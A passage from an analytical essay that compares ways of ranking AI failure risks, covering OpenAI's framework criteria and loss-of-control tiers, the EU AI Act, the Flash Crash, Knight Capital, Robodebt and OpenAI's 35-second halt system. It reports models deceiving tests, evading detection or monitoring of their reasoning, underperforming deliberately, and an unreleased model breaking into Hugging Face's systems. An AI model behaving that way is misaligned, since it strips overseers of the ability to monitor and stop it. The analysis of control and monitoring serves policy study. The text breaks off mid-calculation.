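Meta also counts loss of control as a catastrophic risk, but it doesn't try to list the harms that might follow because it considers many of them, and their timing, unforeseeable. It looks instead for an earlier loss of the ability to evaluate an AI system before deployment or to monitor it in operation. Neither loss has to cause immediate harm, so both presumably qualify as irremediable rather than instantaneous. Meta defines loss of control as humans having no feasible way to regain control, and assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow.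 The advantage of this approach is that engineers can test for a missing safeguard without having to foresee the disaster it might lead to.

### The test settings

Applying OpenAI's criteria to settings means treating each setting's failure as the outcome in question. The first two criteria do little to separate the four, although a failure as rare as D's would be hard to measure. The other three give these results:

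| Setting | Severe | Net new | Immediate | Irremediable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Trading agent | No, $500 million | No | Yes | Mostly not |
| B. Benefits-scoring system | No, $4 billion | No | No | Mostly, if this means repair |
| C. Air-defence system | No, 150 deaths | No | Yes | Yes |
| D. Nuclear early warning | Yes, 100 million deaths | Arguably not | Yes | Yes |

A, B and C all fall far short of the severity threshold. To reach it, C would have to kill about 13 times as many people, and B would have to do 50 times as much damage. Only D is above it. If severity and the fifth criterion were the only tests, D would rank first, whereas the military matrix, the risk priority number and NVIDIA's score all rank it last.

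D probably fails on "net new", however, because a faulty radar or an officer's mistake could already have caused a false alarm and started a nuclear war in 2021, without any AI. D could pass if the outcome were described more narrowly, as a nuclear war after an AI system misled the officers on duty, which was not possible then. OpenAI's wording also allows for differences in scale, cost and perpetrator. Biological weapons can therefore qualify even though states have long been able to make them, since a novice who builds one with a model's help is a new kind of perpetrator. D involves no such difference, because the same officers would start the same war.

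The criterion covers outcomes that AI makes possible, so it can miss cases where AI only makes an outcome more likely. Suppose bad advice from AI doubled the annual chance of accidental nuclear war from one in a million to two in a million. Expected harm would rise by 100 harm units a year, more than A or B causes in total, but the criterion could miss this increase because accidental nuclear war was already possible.

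The other three settings fail on "net new" too. Conventional software can lose half a billion dollars, clerks can wrongly refuse benefits, and Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. The criterion will exclude most settings in which AI takes over work from people or older programs. That may be reasonable for a company deciding which new dangers its models create, but it is a poor fit for someone asking where a loss of control would be worst, because a death is just as serious if an older system could also have caused it.

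### What a screen can and can't do

The main advantage of a severity screen is that no number of small harms can outrank a catastrophe. If failures in B became twice as common, ranking by expected harm would put the benefits office above nuclear war, but B would still be below OpenAI's floor. D's result is the same whether its failures happen once in a thousand years or once in a billion, which is useful when nobody can estimate how often they happen. Since the screen doesn't multiply grades, relabelling them can't change the result.

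But the cutoff can produce absurd results if deaths from separate incidents aren't counted together. A system that killed 900 people every year would not meet the severity criterion, while one that killed 2,000 people once in a million years would, even though the first has 450,000 times as many expected deaths.

The screen also doesn't rank the risks that pass. OpenAI's three Tracked Categories have equal status, and it uses the High and Critical thresholds to grade models within a category, not to compare categories. When OpenAI does set priorities, it does so separately from the screen. For example, it tests biological capabilities before chemical ones because the potential harm is greater. The screen doesn't rank the risks that fail either, so A, B and C are tied.

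### Persuasion and nuclear risks

When OpenAI applied the criteria in its 2025 revision, it removed persuasion, which it had previously tracked, from the framework entirely. It made nuclear and radiological capabilities a Research Category, a label for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't meet the five criteria.

OpenAI said it dropped persuasion because many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole and because the risks don't fit its criteria. It didn't say which criterion they fail. Severity seems most likely, because OpenAI mentions its definition of severe harm in the same sentence, but the fifth criterion could also exclude a slow influence campaign that others can expose. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying,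 and investigations of misuse.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz finds this unconvincing. The 2023 version of the framework set the Critical threshold for persuasion at a model that could get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Mowshowitz argues that society could not cope with such a model even if it knew in advance, and that the framework is meant to track risks long before they become problems.

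The objection is strong for high levels of the capability. A model that persuasive could talk the officers in D out of checking a false warning. The result would be far above the severity floor, which would not be true of a chatbot that changes a few votes. How severe persuasion can be depends on where the model runs, and a list of capabilities leaves that out.

OpenAI gives more specific reasons for moving nuclear risks. Building a working weapon requires classified expertise, fissile material and specialised equipment. OpenAI concludes that nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. The capability therefore seems to fail the measurability criterion, though OpenAI doesn't name it here either. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about weapons. The move doesn't affect D, because the category covers help with making or obtaining weapons, not advice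 to the officers who already control them.

Requiring measurability means that OpenAI may watch a risk less closely because it understands the risk less well. FMEA does the opposite, giving a higher score to failures that are hard to detect. OpenAI's choice is understandable, because test results trigger its safeguards and a category without tests would never trigger any. But the choice particularly affects loss of control. The other four Research Categories are acting for long periods without human direction, deliberately underperforming in tests, surviving and replicating independently, and undermining safeguards. These describe a loss of control more directly than anything on the tracked list. They do have some effect, since OpenAI plans to respond to long-range autonomy by requiring a report on safeguards against misalignment for any model that reaches High or Critical in a Tracked Category.

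### The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026

A year later, OpenAI included persuasion and loss of control in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026). It published the document on 28 May to explain how it meets new legal requirements, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The new document addresses a Californian law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The EU code lists speed and irreversibility among the features of a systemic risk.

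Its definition of systemic risk includes any foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths, or 1 billion dollars of property damage or losses, in a single incident. The death threshold is about a fortieth of the earlier one, and the money threshold about a two-hundredth. C and D would qualify on severity. A would still fail, and B would qualify only if three years of wrong decisions count as one incident. In practice the document covers only the most advanced models, so a simple scoring program in a benefits office would be outside its scope anyway.

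The *Frontier Governance Framework* does not repeat the five criteria. Under it, a harm need not be new, immediate or irremediable to count. OpenAI says it considers the scale and probability of harm when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but it gives no formula for combining them.

The document covers four areas: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference; and loss of control. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and has set no risk tiers for it. It still thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Loss of control does have tiers. At the lowest, a model deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted tests. At the middle tier, it matches a human expert on long tasks and can reliably evade detection. At the highest, even monitoring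 its reasoning can't rule out that it is evading control. These tiers are also exploratory, apart from the parts on self-improvement. They depend on the model and not on where it is used, so the same model would be in the same tier in a benefits office and in a missile battery.

### The rewrite announced in August 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes two developments behind the company's latest safety measures. An unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence suggested that another model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that the framework,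 most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fits the systems the company is building.

OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke out, because it had underestimated what the model could do. Its new monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity and adds about 20 percent to the computing needed. Half an hour would be very quick for a failure like B's, but too slow for one like A's or C's.

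In the 2025 text, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but it does not seem to have done so. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September, rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity and linked to the April 2025 version. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework for its new training practices. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no new version among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, still uses the same three Tracked Categories. The card, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates the larger model, GPT-6.2 Astra, Critical for cybersecurity and High in the other two.

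OpenAI therefore does not appear to have published the new text, and the fifth criterion stands as written in 2025. It is unknown whether OpenAI will keep it in the rewrite. Its stated reasons for the rewrite mostly concern how to contain and monitor models during training, and don't suggest that it is dissatisfied with how it chooses which risks to track.

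## The EU AI Act's combination of probability and severity

The EU AI Act's ranking of AI uses is law in 27 countries, whereas OpenAI chose its own five criteria and can rewrite them. The Act bans some practices, imposes detailed requirements on high-risk uses, and leaves most others alone apart from some transparency duties. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two routes to high-risk status. One is for AI in products that already need an outside safety check, such as lifts and medical devices. The other is for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement.

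The Act defines risk as the "combination" of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. EU product safety law has almost the same definition (EUR-Lex, 2026), but it also has a procedure for applying it. An annex to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/3173* (2024) sets out how assessors start with a harm scenario, then determine its severity, its probability and finally the level of risk. The AI Act has no such annex. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that EU institutions have presented no specific method for calculating risk, from the Commission's 2021 impact assessment to its recent guidelines.

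The definition has not changed since 2024. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended other parts of the Act in July 2026, mainly to delay the high-risk rules. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, those rules will apply to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, while the original bans have applied since February 2025.

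### Four readings of "combination"

Gasiola and colleagues distinguish several ways to combine probability and severity. The simplest uses expected risk, which is the same as expected harm, and classifies a system as high-risk if it exceeds a threshold. They object that this method can classify an extreme but very improbable harm as minimal.

In a balancing analysis, the regulator considers the expected risk without regulation, the benefits of the system's purpose, how much regulation would reduce the risk, and what it would cost companies and authorities. The regulator then chooses the lightest classification that leaves an acceptable balance. Two equally dangerous systems can therefore fall into different classes because one is more useful or cheaper to regulate. That makes sense for a legislator, but it ranks settings by how much regulation they justify rather than by how bad a failure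 would be.

Under a severity-first approach, the regulator sets a minimum severity and estimates probabilities only for the systems that reach it. A probability-first approach starts with a minimum probability instead. Suppose the cutoffs are a severity of 100 harm units, a frequency of one failure in 20 years, and an expected harm of 10 units a year. The regulator applies either the severity or the frequency cutoff first, then regulates the systems that meet it and also reach the expected-harm cutoff.

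| Setting | Severity (harm units) | Failures a year | Expected harm a year | Severity first | Probability first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Trading agent | 50 | 1 | 50 | Not regulated | Regulated |
| B. Benefits-scoring system | 400 | 0.2 | 80 | Regulated | Regulated |
| C. Air-defence system | 150 | 0.1 | 15 | Regulated | Regulated |
| D. Nuclear early warning | 100 million | 0.000001 | 100 | Regulated | Not regulated |

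A regulator that used expected harm alone would regulate all four settings. The severity cutoff removes the trading agent, and the frequency cutoff removes the nuclear system. The order of the steps matters because each approach uses only one of the two initial cutoffs. If the regulator required systems to reach both cutoffs, it would select B and C in either order.

A severity-first regulator could also rank the four settings by severity, giving the order D, B, C, A. This order agrees with expected harm on five of the six pairs, reversing only A and C. It does better than the military matrix, the risk priority number and NVIDIA's score, partly because severity varies more than frequency among these settings. Ranking by severity would do badly for settings with similar severities and very different frequencies.

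Assessing severity first has a practical advantage, because probabilities are often hard to estimate and the regulator needs them only for the severe cases. It also needs only an ordinal scale for the severity cutoff, whereas expected risk needs a ratio scale from the start. A ratio scale is hard to build for the Act, which protects health, safety and fundamental rights. The Commission's impact assessment concluded that effects on fundamental rights could not be quantified, at least in money. Courts do sometimes assign them a monetary value. Gasiola and colleagues cite a case in which an EU court awarded 400 euros to a man whose personal data the Commission had unlawfully transferred abroad. But few people would accept such awards as a general way to weigh privacy against lives.

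*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) proposes assessing risk without the calculation. Assessors would go through the situations in which people might deploy a system, identify the rights that each would promote or damage, and set priorities where rights conflict. This is closer to how judges reason, but it produces arguments about individual systems that would be hard to turn into a ranking of many.

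### The case for a severity-first reading

Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act combines a balancing analysis with a severity-first approach. They base this on the prohibited practices in Article 5, the Annex III list and the exemption in Article 6(3).

They argue from Article 5 that a pure expected-risk rule would tolerate a very severe harm if it were improbable enough, whereas the Act bans some practices whatever their probability. They cite the ban on police use of real-time face recognition and similar methods in public places, which has a few exceptions. This example is weak because the harm is likely, since everyone who walks past the camera loses some privacy. If that loss is severe, its expected harm is also high, so an expected-risk rule would ban the practice too. A ban on something very harmful but very unlikely could distinguish the Act's approach from an expected-risk rule,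 but they don't give an example of one.

Other bans include a test of likelihood. The Act prohibits AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities only if it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Since 2 December 2026, newly added rules have also banned AI that makes child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider whose system has another purpose breaks these newer rules only if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards. Gasiola and colleagues treat the older likelihood tests as a second step after judging severity. That reading is possible, but an expected-risk rule would also need both factors.

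The Act's exceptions suggest that it balances how intrusive a use of AI is against its purpose. Employers may not use AI to infer their workers' emotions except for medical or safety reasons. The intrusion is the same in either case, so only the purpose can explain why the Act treats them differently.

Annex III is also ambiguous evidence. Gasiola and colleagues take it to contain only uses with high-severity impacts. It includes safety components in the electricity supply, where a failure could kill people, but also software that filters job applications. Wrongly rejecting one applicant is far less severe than a blackout, so such software is presumably included because it affects many people. If its severity is the total effect on all applicants, then severity already includes how often the harm happens, and it is unclear what the probability step would add.

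The exemption in Article 6(3) fits the severity-first reading better. It lets a provider treat an Annex III system as not high-risk if the system poses no significant risk of harm, which looks like a second step after selection by severity. However, none of the four conditions for the exemption is about probability. They cover systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of finished human work, detect patterns in earlier decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepare for an assessment. Such systems have little influence on decisions, which lowers both the probability and the severity of harm. A system that profiles people never qualifies, however improbable the harm.

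The Act can therefore plausibly be read as ranking risks by severity first, but the text does not clearly favour that reading over ranking by expected risk, with very high severities assigned to violations of rights. The Commission's draft guidelines don't settle the question, and they are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation.

### Risk hacking

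A provider that uses the exemption assesses its own system and must document the assessment. It has an incentive to rate the risk as low, because a high-risk system brings many obligations. Gasiola and colleagues use the term "risk hacking" for the danger that providers or deployers will choose whichever interpretation of risk suits them.

One way is to redefine the event. Suppose an AI system has 10 million conversations a year, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of seriously harming someone. The harm is as improbable in one conversation as setting D's nuclear war is in a year. Over a year, however, the provider should expect about ten such harms, and the chance of at least one is above 99.99 percent if the conversations are independent. The US military standard also leaves open how to define the event.

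A provider can also lower its estimate of risk by collecting less data. It may estimate the probability of a failure by dividing the number of failures observed by the number of cases tested. If the true rate is one in 1,000, a test of 100 cases has about a 90 percent chance of finding no failures. The estimated probability is then zero, and so is the estimated risk, however severe the harm. A test of 5,000 cases would miss the problem less than 1 percent of the time, so the more careful provider will usually report the higher risk.

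A regulator could reverse this incentive by requiring an upper confidence bound, roughly the highest failure rate still compatible with the test results. The 95 percent bound is about 3 percent after 100 tests without a failure and about 0.06 percent after 5,000, so testing a system less would make it look riskier. Gasiola and colleagues mention such bounds as one cautious option, but they hold that no single interpretation of probability suits every case and recommend requiring estimates under several.

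A severity-first rule does not prevent risk hacking, because providers can also redefine severity. For example, setting B does 4 billion dollars of damage. If that damage is spread over 400,000 claimants, each loses 10,000 dollars, or a thousandth of a harm unit. An office that measured severity per claimant would put B far below a cutoff of 100 units.

Providers might also try to avoid the high-risk category by how they describe a system's purpose, since classification depends on intended use. The European Commission's draft guidelines would limit this by treating a general-purpose system as high-risk if its documents present it as broadly applicable without consistently excluding high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them. National market surveillance authorities supervise the providers' assessments.

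Risk hacking is so far a prediction based on incentives. Gasiola and colleagues report no cases, and there is little evidence to examine because the high-risk rules do not apply yet.

### Criteria without weights

The Commission can add a use to Annex III if it belongs to one of the areas already there and its risk is at least as great as that of the uses on the list. This requires a comparison of risks, and Article 7(2) gives eleven criteria for making it:

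| Subject | Criteria in Article 7(2) |
|---|---|
| The system | Its intended purpose; how widely people use it or are likely to; the nature and amount of its data; its autonomy and whether a human can override it |
| The harm | Harm already done or significant concerns about its likelihood; its potential extent, including its intensity and the number of people affected; how easily people can correct or reverse the outcome |
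| The people affected | How far they depend on the outcome and whether they can opt out; how vulnerable they are or how much less power they have than the deployer |
| Other considerations | The size and likelihood of the benefits; existing EU law on redress and prevention |

The Act gives these criteria no weights or minimum scores. The Commission must take all of them into account, but two officials could do this carefully and still rank the same two uses in opposite orders. The list also provides no formula for the "combination" of probability and severity, since it mixes them with benefits and existing law. The inclusion of benefits supports the balancing reading.

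The Act's list of criteria includes reversibility, but this criterion hardly helps to distinguish between candidate uses. The Act never counts harm to health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible, and a use can join Annex III only if it threatens one of them. Every serious candidate is therefore rated the same on reversibility, whether its victims recover 10 percent of what they lost or 90 percent. The list does not include speed. The closest criterion is the possibility of human override, because nobody can override a decision whose effects are already complete.

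Speed does appear in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for the developers of the most advanced models to meet their duties under the Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code lists features that help developers identify systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from such models. Three are essential: the risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely. Six others contribute:

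- the risk grows with the model's capabilities
- it grows with the model's reach
- it can materialise rapidly, "potentially outpacing mitigations"
- it can set off other risks or chain reactions
- it is difficult or impossible to reverse
- a few actors or events can cause disproportionate harm

The code's version of speed is close to an intervention window because it compares the pace of the harm with the pace of the response. Its version of reversibility is more useful than the Act's because it depends on the effort, resources or time a remedy would take. Unlike OpenAI's fifth criterion, the code does not require a risk to be either fast or irreversible. But it does not weight its six features, so it provides no way to decide whether speed or irreversibility matters more. By analogy, it could not rank the trading agent in A, which is fast and mostly reversible, against the benefits system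 in B, which is slow and mostly irreversible.

Developers who sign the code must assess loss of control, along with three other risks, whatever features their model has. The code defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Signatories then estimate the risk's probability and severity, and may express the result as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution. They may, for example, report a risk as "unlikely" and "high impact". Like the Act, the code lets developers choose how to combine probability and severity.

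### The test settings

| Setting | Status under the Act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A. Trading agent | Apparently not high-risk | Not among the uses in Annex III |
| B. Benefits-scoring system | High-risk | Annex III covers decisions on public benefits |
| C. Air-defence system | Outside the Act | Military purpose |
| D. Nuclear early warning | Outside the Act | Military purpose |

B is the clearest case. Annex III includes AI that public authorities use to judge whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The office probably could not use the exemption, because scoring claimants on their personal circumstances is profiling. This classification assumes that B is an AI system as the Act defines it, meaning that it infers from its inputs how to produce its outputs. The European Commission notes that not every automated decision-making system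 meets that definition. A program that only applied a fixed formula written by officials could do the same damage and still fall outside the Act.

The delay also affects B. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a high-risk system already in use when the rules start to apply is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems for public authorities must comply in any case, but the Commission's draft guidelines give them until 2 August 2030. If B were already running and started to go wrong today, all three years of harm could build up before the office had to comply.

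The trading agent in A does not seem to fit any of the eight areas. The nearest is access to essential services, which includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance but not trading. The Commission can add uses only within existing areas, so legislators would have to create a new area to cover A. They may have seen no need, because the EU already regulates algorithmic trading through its financial markets law. A may therefore rank below B as much because another law covers trading as because legislators judged it less risky.

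The ranking does not include C and D. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the amendments of July 2026 left that paragraph unchanged. Because of the word "exclusively", a company that sold the same image-recognition system to an army and an airport would still have to comply with the Act for the airport. The Act's recitals give two reasons for the exclusion, neither of which concerns how much harm such systems could do: the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and international law is the more appropriate framework for military AI.

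The Act treats the remaining risk of an ordinary unlisted use as acceptable, but it does not assess military uses at all, so the absence of C and D from Annex III does not mean that they scored low. Gasiola and colleagues find that the Act puts severity first. If legislators applied that principle to all four settings, D would rank first and C third. Readers who use Annex III as a shortlist of dangerous settings need another source for the military ones.

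## Fast and reversible against slow and permanent: the 2010 Flash Crash and Robodebt

The EU's code of practice and OpenAI's fifth criterion mention both speed and irreversibility without weighing one against the other, and NVIDIA's hazard score counts them equally. Three well-documented failures of automation give some idea of how to weigh them. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within half an hour. In 2012, a faulty program brought the trading firm Knight Capital close to bankruptcy in 45 minutes. From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme sent hundreds of thousands of people unlawful demands for money. These programs followed fixed rules and were not AI in the present sense, but the cases are still useful evidence of how people detect, stop and repair automated harm.

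### The Flash Crash

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) investigated the crash together. Their final report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), begins with one large sale on a day when traders were already nervous. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund group started to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. The group used a program that kept its sales at 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. The group had handled an earlier sale partly by hand, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time the program sold all 75,000 in 20 minutes.

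High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts and then began selling them to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The fund's program set its selling rate by trading volume, so this trading made it sell faster even though few new buyers had appeared. The E-Mini fell more than 5 percent in four and a half minutes, and standing orders to buy it shrank to less than 1 percent of that morning's level.

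At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's computers paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause with the recovery because it gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. The timing fits that explanation, but CME Group has reason to praise its own safeguard, and nobody can know what prices would have done without the pause.

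Individual shares took longer to recover. Many firms had designed their trading programs to stop when prices moved too far, and staff then had to work out whether the prices were real or a data error. Some firms withdrew altogether. With no serious buyers left for certain shares, orders to sell at any price were matched with placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to honour. Some shares sold for a penny, and others for $100,000. However, CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) reports that about 86 percent of securities stayed within 10 percent of their 2:40 price, even at their lowest point.

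By about 3:00 most prices were back to normal. Schapiro (2010), the SEC's chairman, told the US Senate in *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge* that the Dow Jones index lost 573 points in five minutes and regained 543 in about a minute and a half. It closed 3.2 percent down for the day, a smaller loss than just before the steepest fall.

After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel every trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 at a price at least 60 percent away from the 2:40 level. This removed more than 20,000 trades in 326 securities. The limit worked like a screening rule, so someone who had sold a $40 share for $15 got it back, while someone who had sold one for $17 did not. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that many more trades at badly depressed prices stood.

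Small investors bore part of the lasting loss. Many had placed stop-loss orders, which sell a share automatically once its price falls below a chosen level. Schapiro (2010), in *Strengthening Our Equity Market Structure*, estimated that the crash triggered more than $2 billion of these orders. Schapiro calculated, only as an illustration, that if each sale was 10 percent below the closing price, the investors lost more than $200 million, which is over 20 harm units. The buyers gained what the sellers lost, so society as a whole lost less than the sellers did.

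The estimated harm from the crash depends heavily on whether the analyst counts losses that people recovered. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* puts the market loss at about $1 trillion, which is 100,000 harm units and 5,000 times the estimate for small investors. But most of that value returned within minutes, and anyone who held their shares throughout ended up losing almost nothing.

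### Knight Capital

Knight Capital handled share orders for other firms and their customers. In late July 2012 it incorrectly installed new code on its order router, the system that sends orders to exchanges. The mistake activated a defective function that Knight had left in the router years earlier. The router then did not register when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more.

On 1 August, according to the SEC, the router sent more than 4 million orders into the market in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight traded 397 million shares in 154 stocks. According to an SEC order against the firm, it was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and large short positions (shares it had sold without owning) in the other 74. The firm lost more than $460 million, or about one harm unit a minute.

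Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that pointed to the fault, but nobody acted on them. Staff therefore had longer to intervene than the 45 minutes of trading.

The markets carried on, but Knight Capital did not recover its money. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) describes the firm as pushed to the edge of bankruptcy. Investors rescued it, and it later merged with a competitor, Getco, as Finextra reports. Knight's loss was nearly as large as the one in test setting A, but A's owners recover most of their money. A fast failure is reversible only if somebody is able and willing to reverse it. The exchanges chose their 60 percent rule in 2010 and could have chosen differently.

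### Robodebt

Robodebt was the popular name for an Australian scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits from as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), the financial regulator APRA's summary of the later public inquiry, explains that the scheme relied heavily on "income averaging". The Department of Human Services took a person's yearly income from tax records and treated it as if they had earned it evenly throughout the year.

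Suppose somebody earned A$26,000 from July to December, then lost their job and claimed benefits from January to June, with no other income. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 over 26 fortnights, so they appear to have earned A$1,000 in each fortnight of unemployment and hidden A$13,000 in total. The method was reliable only for people with steady wages, and people with irregular work are more likely to need benefits. Its errors were therefore systematic, as in the benefits system of test setting B.

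The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to Mortgage Business. *Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for the inquiry, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. It pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, or just under A$2,000 each, often through private debt collectors. The Prime Minister of Australia's statement on the inquiry's findings, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, counts more than 500,000 victims, perhaps because it uses a wider definition.

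People noticed the errors long before the scheme ended. The report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme describes, in its summary, heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The Prime Minister said in a statement that victims, public servants, community organisations and legal experts had raised concerns, and that ministers dismissed or ignored them. The statement comes from a government that had replaced the one responsible, but the inquiry's dates support its main point, since the scheme continued for almost three years after the criticism became widespread. In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely on averaged income, and the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful late that year.

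Most of the money was recoverable. In 2020 the government reduced to zero all debts based wholly or partly on averaging, and it settled a class action for A$1.2 billion, according to The New Daily (2023). Field, in *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*, agrees that the government had cancelled or repaid most of the debts, but argues that this could not compensate people for the stress. Many had been living on benefits below the poverty line. Canberra Daily reports that the scheme was also linked to a number of suicides.

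Robodebt was therefore slow but only partly permanent. The government could return A$2,000 to a claimant but not undo several years of fear about a debt the claimant did not owe. An analyst who measured reversibility by the share of money repaid would rate the scheme almost fully reversible and miss its worst effects.

### Speed and the intervention window

At 70 US cents to the Australian dollar, the A$752 million the government pursued comes to about 53 harm units, compared with 46 for Knight's loss. Robodebt took about 50,000 times as long to do similar financial damage. It was still no milder, because the people who paid were much poorer than Knight's shareholders and had no investors to rescue them.

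Speed is not itself a harm. If two failures each do 100 units of harm, and nobody can intervene in either, they are equally harmful even if one takes a second and the other takes three years. A sudden disaster can sometimes do more damage than a gradual one, for instance because hospitals cannot treat everyone at once, but the analyst can record the extra deaths under severity without scoring speed separately.

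Speed matters because it shortens the intervention window. For a harm that builds at a steady rate, the damage before anyone stops it is:

harm done = rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop)

The damage from some failures also has a ceiling, because they end by themselves or run out of things to harm. If the damage reaches that ceiling before the response takes effect, responding a little faster prevents none of it.

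In the Flash Crash, the exchange's computers detected the problem, made the decision and stopped trading without waiting for a person. Knight had warning signs before its losses, but had assigned nobody to read them. In Robodebt, detection took at most 18 months and the decision took almost three years. If the harm had built up evenly, about two-thirds of it would have come after public criticism became widespread. Slowness helps only if somebody is watching and is able and willing to stop the process.

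A ranking should therefore compare the speed of the harm with the speed of the likely response. The benefits system in B does harm at the same rate whether or not the office has an auditor, but having one may cut the total damage to a third. If speed were scored separately, an office with an auditor and one without would get the same credit for slow harm.

A slow failure gives a future government or a court time to act, and it should get credit for the amount of harm that such a response is likely to prevent. A court did help to end Robodebt, whereas no court could have acted in time to stop Knight's router. But the response to Robodebt came too late to prevent most of the harm.

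### OpenAI's 35-second halt

Engineers can often find ways to respond to failures faster, though they can rarely slow the failures themselves. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced a system for stopping models running on its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

Every research job gets an identification number. Each time the job asks a model for output, the computers that run the model check with the Control Room service whether the job may continue. To stop a job, a person or an automatic monitor marks its number as terminated, and the computers refuse its further requests. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that the delay comes from a cache, a temporary store of recent answers that keeps the checks from overloading the service. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. If the Control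 Room service itself fails, all models on the research computers stop. The system does not cover the models OpenAI's customers use, which have separate controls.

The 35 seconds cover only the last of the three delays. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* describes a case from September 2026, before the system was introduced. A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Staff were unsure whether to stop the run and ended it by hand two and a half hours after the review began. A faster switch would have made little difference while they were still deciding. If the monitor had sent the stop order automatically, the run could have ended in less than 16 minutes.

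Knight lost about $10 million a minute in the market. At that rate, a halt within 35 seconds would limit the loss to roughly $6 million, but taking 15 minutes to detect the problem would add more than $150 million. The September response would have taken longer than Knight's entire failure. In a benefits office, the switch's speed would hardly matter, because 35 seconds is very short compared with the years it can take to decide to use it.

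Stopping a model also does not undo what it has already done, such as sending orders to an exchange. One way to limit this harm is to restrict what the model can reach before anyone stops it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training the company's most advanced models without live internet access, inside several layers of isolation. Harm can then build up less quickly, so less of it occurs in the time it takes to respond.

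Automatic halts are harder to arrange in a war. *Preventing a flash war* by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes circuit breakers for military AI, modelled on those that stock exchanges introduced after 2010. International treaties would require AI weapons to scale back their attacks when a measure of escalation rose too fast, while surveillance continued. The paper also describes two problems with the proposal. A battlefield has no central authority that can stop everyone at once, as an exchange can, and an aggressor might reach its goals without triggering the breaker. The exchanges could also cancel trades after the Flash Crash, but no one could cancel a strike after it happened.

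### The weight of a reversed harm

We can calculate how much permanence would have to matter for either the trading agent in A or the benefits system in B to rank above the other. Let c be the weight of a harm that people later reverse, relative to a permanent harm of the same size. Reversed harm does not count if c is 0 and counts as much as permanent harm if c is 1.

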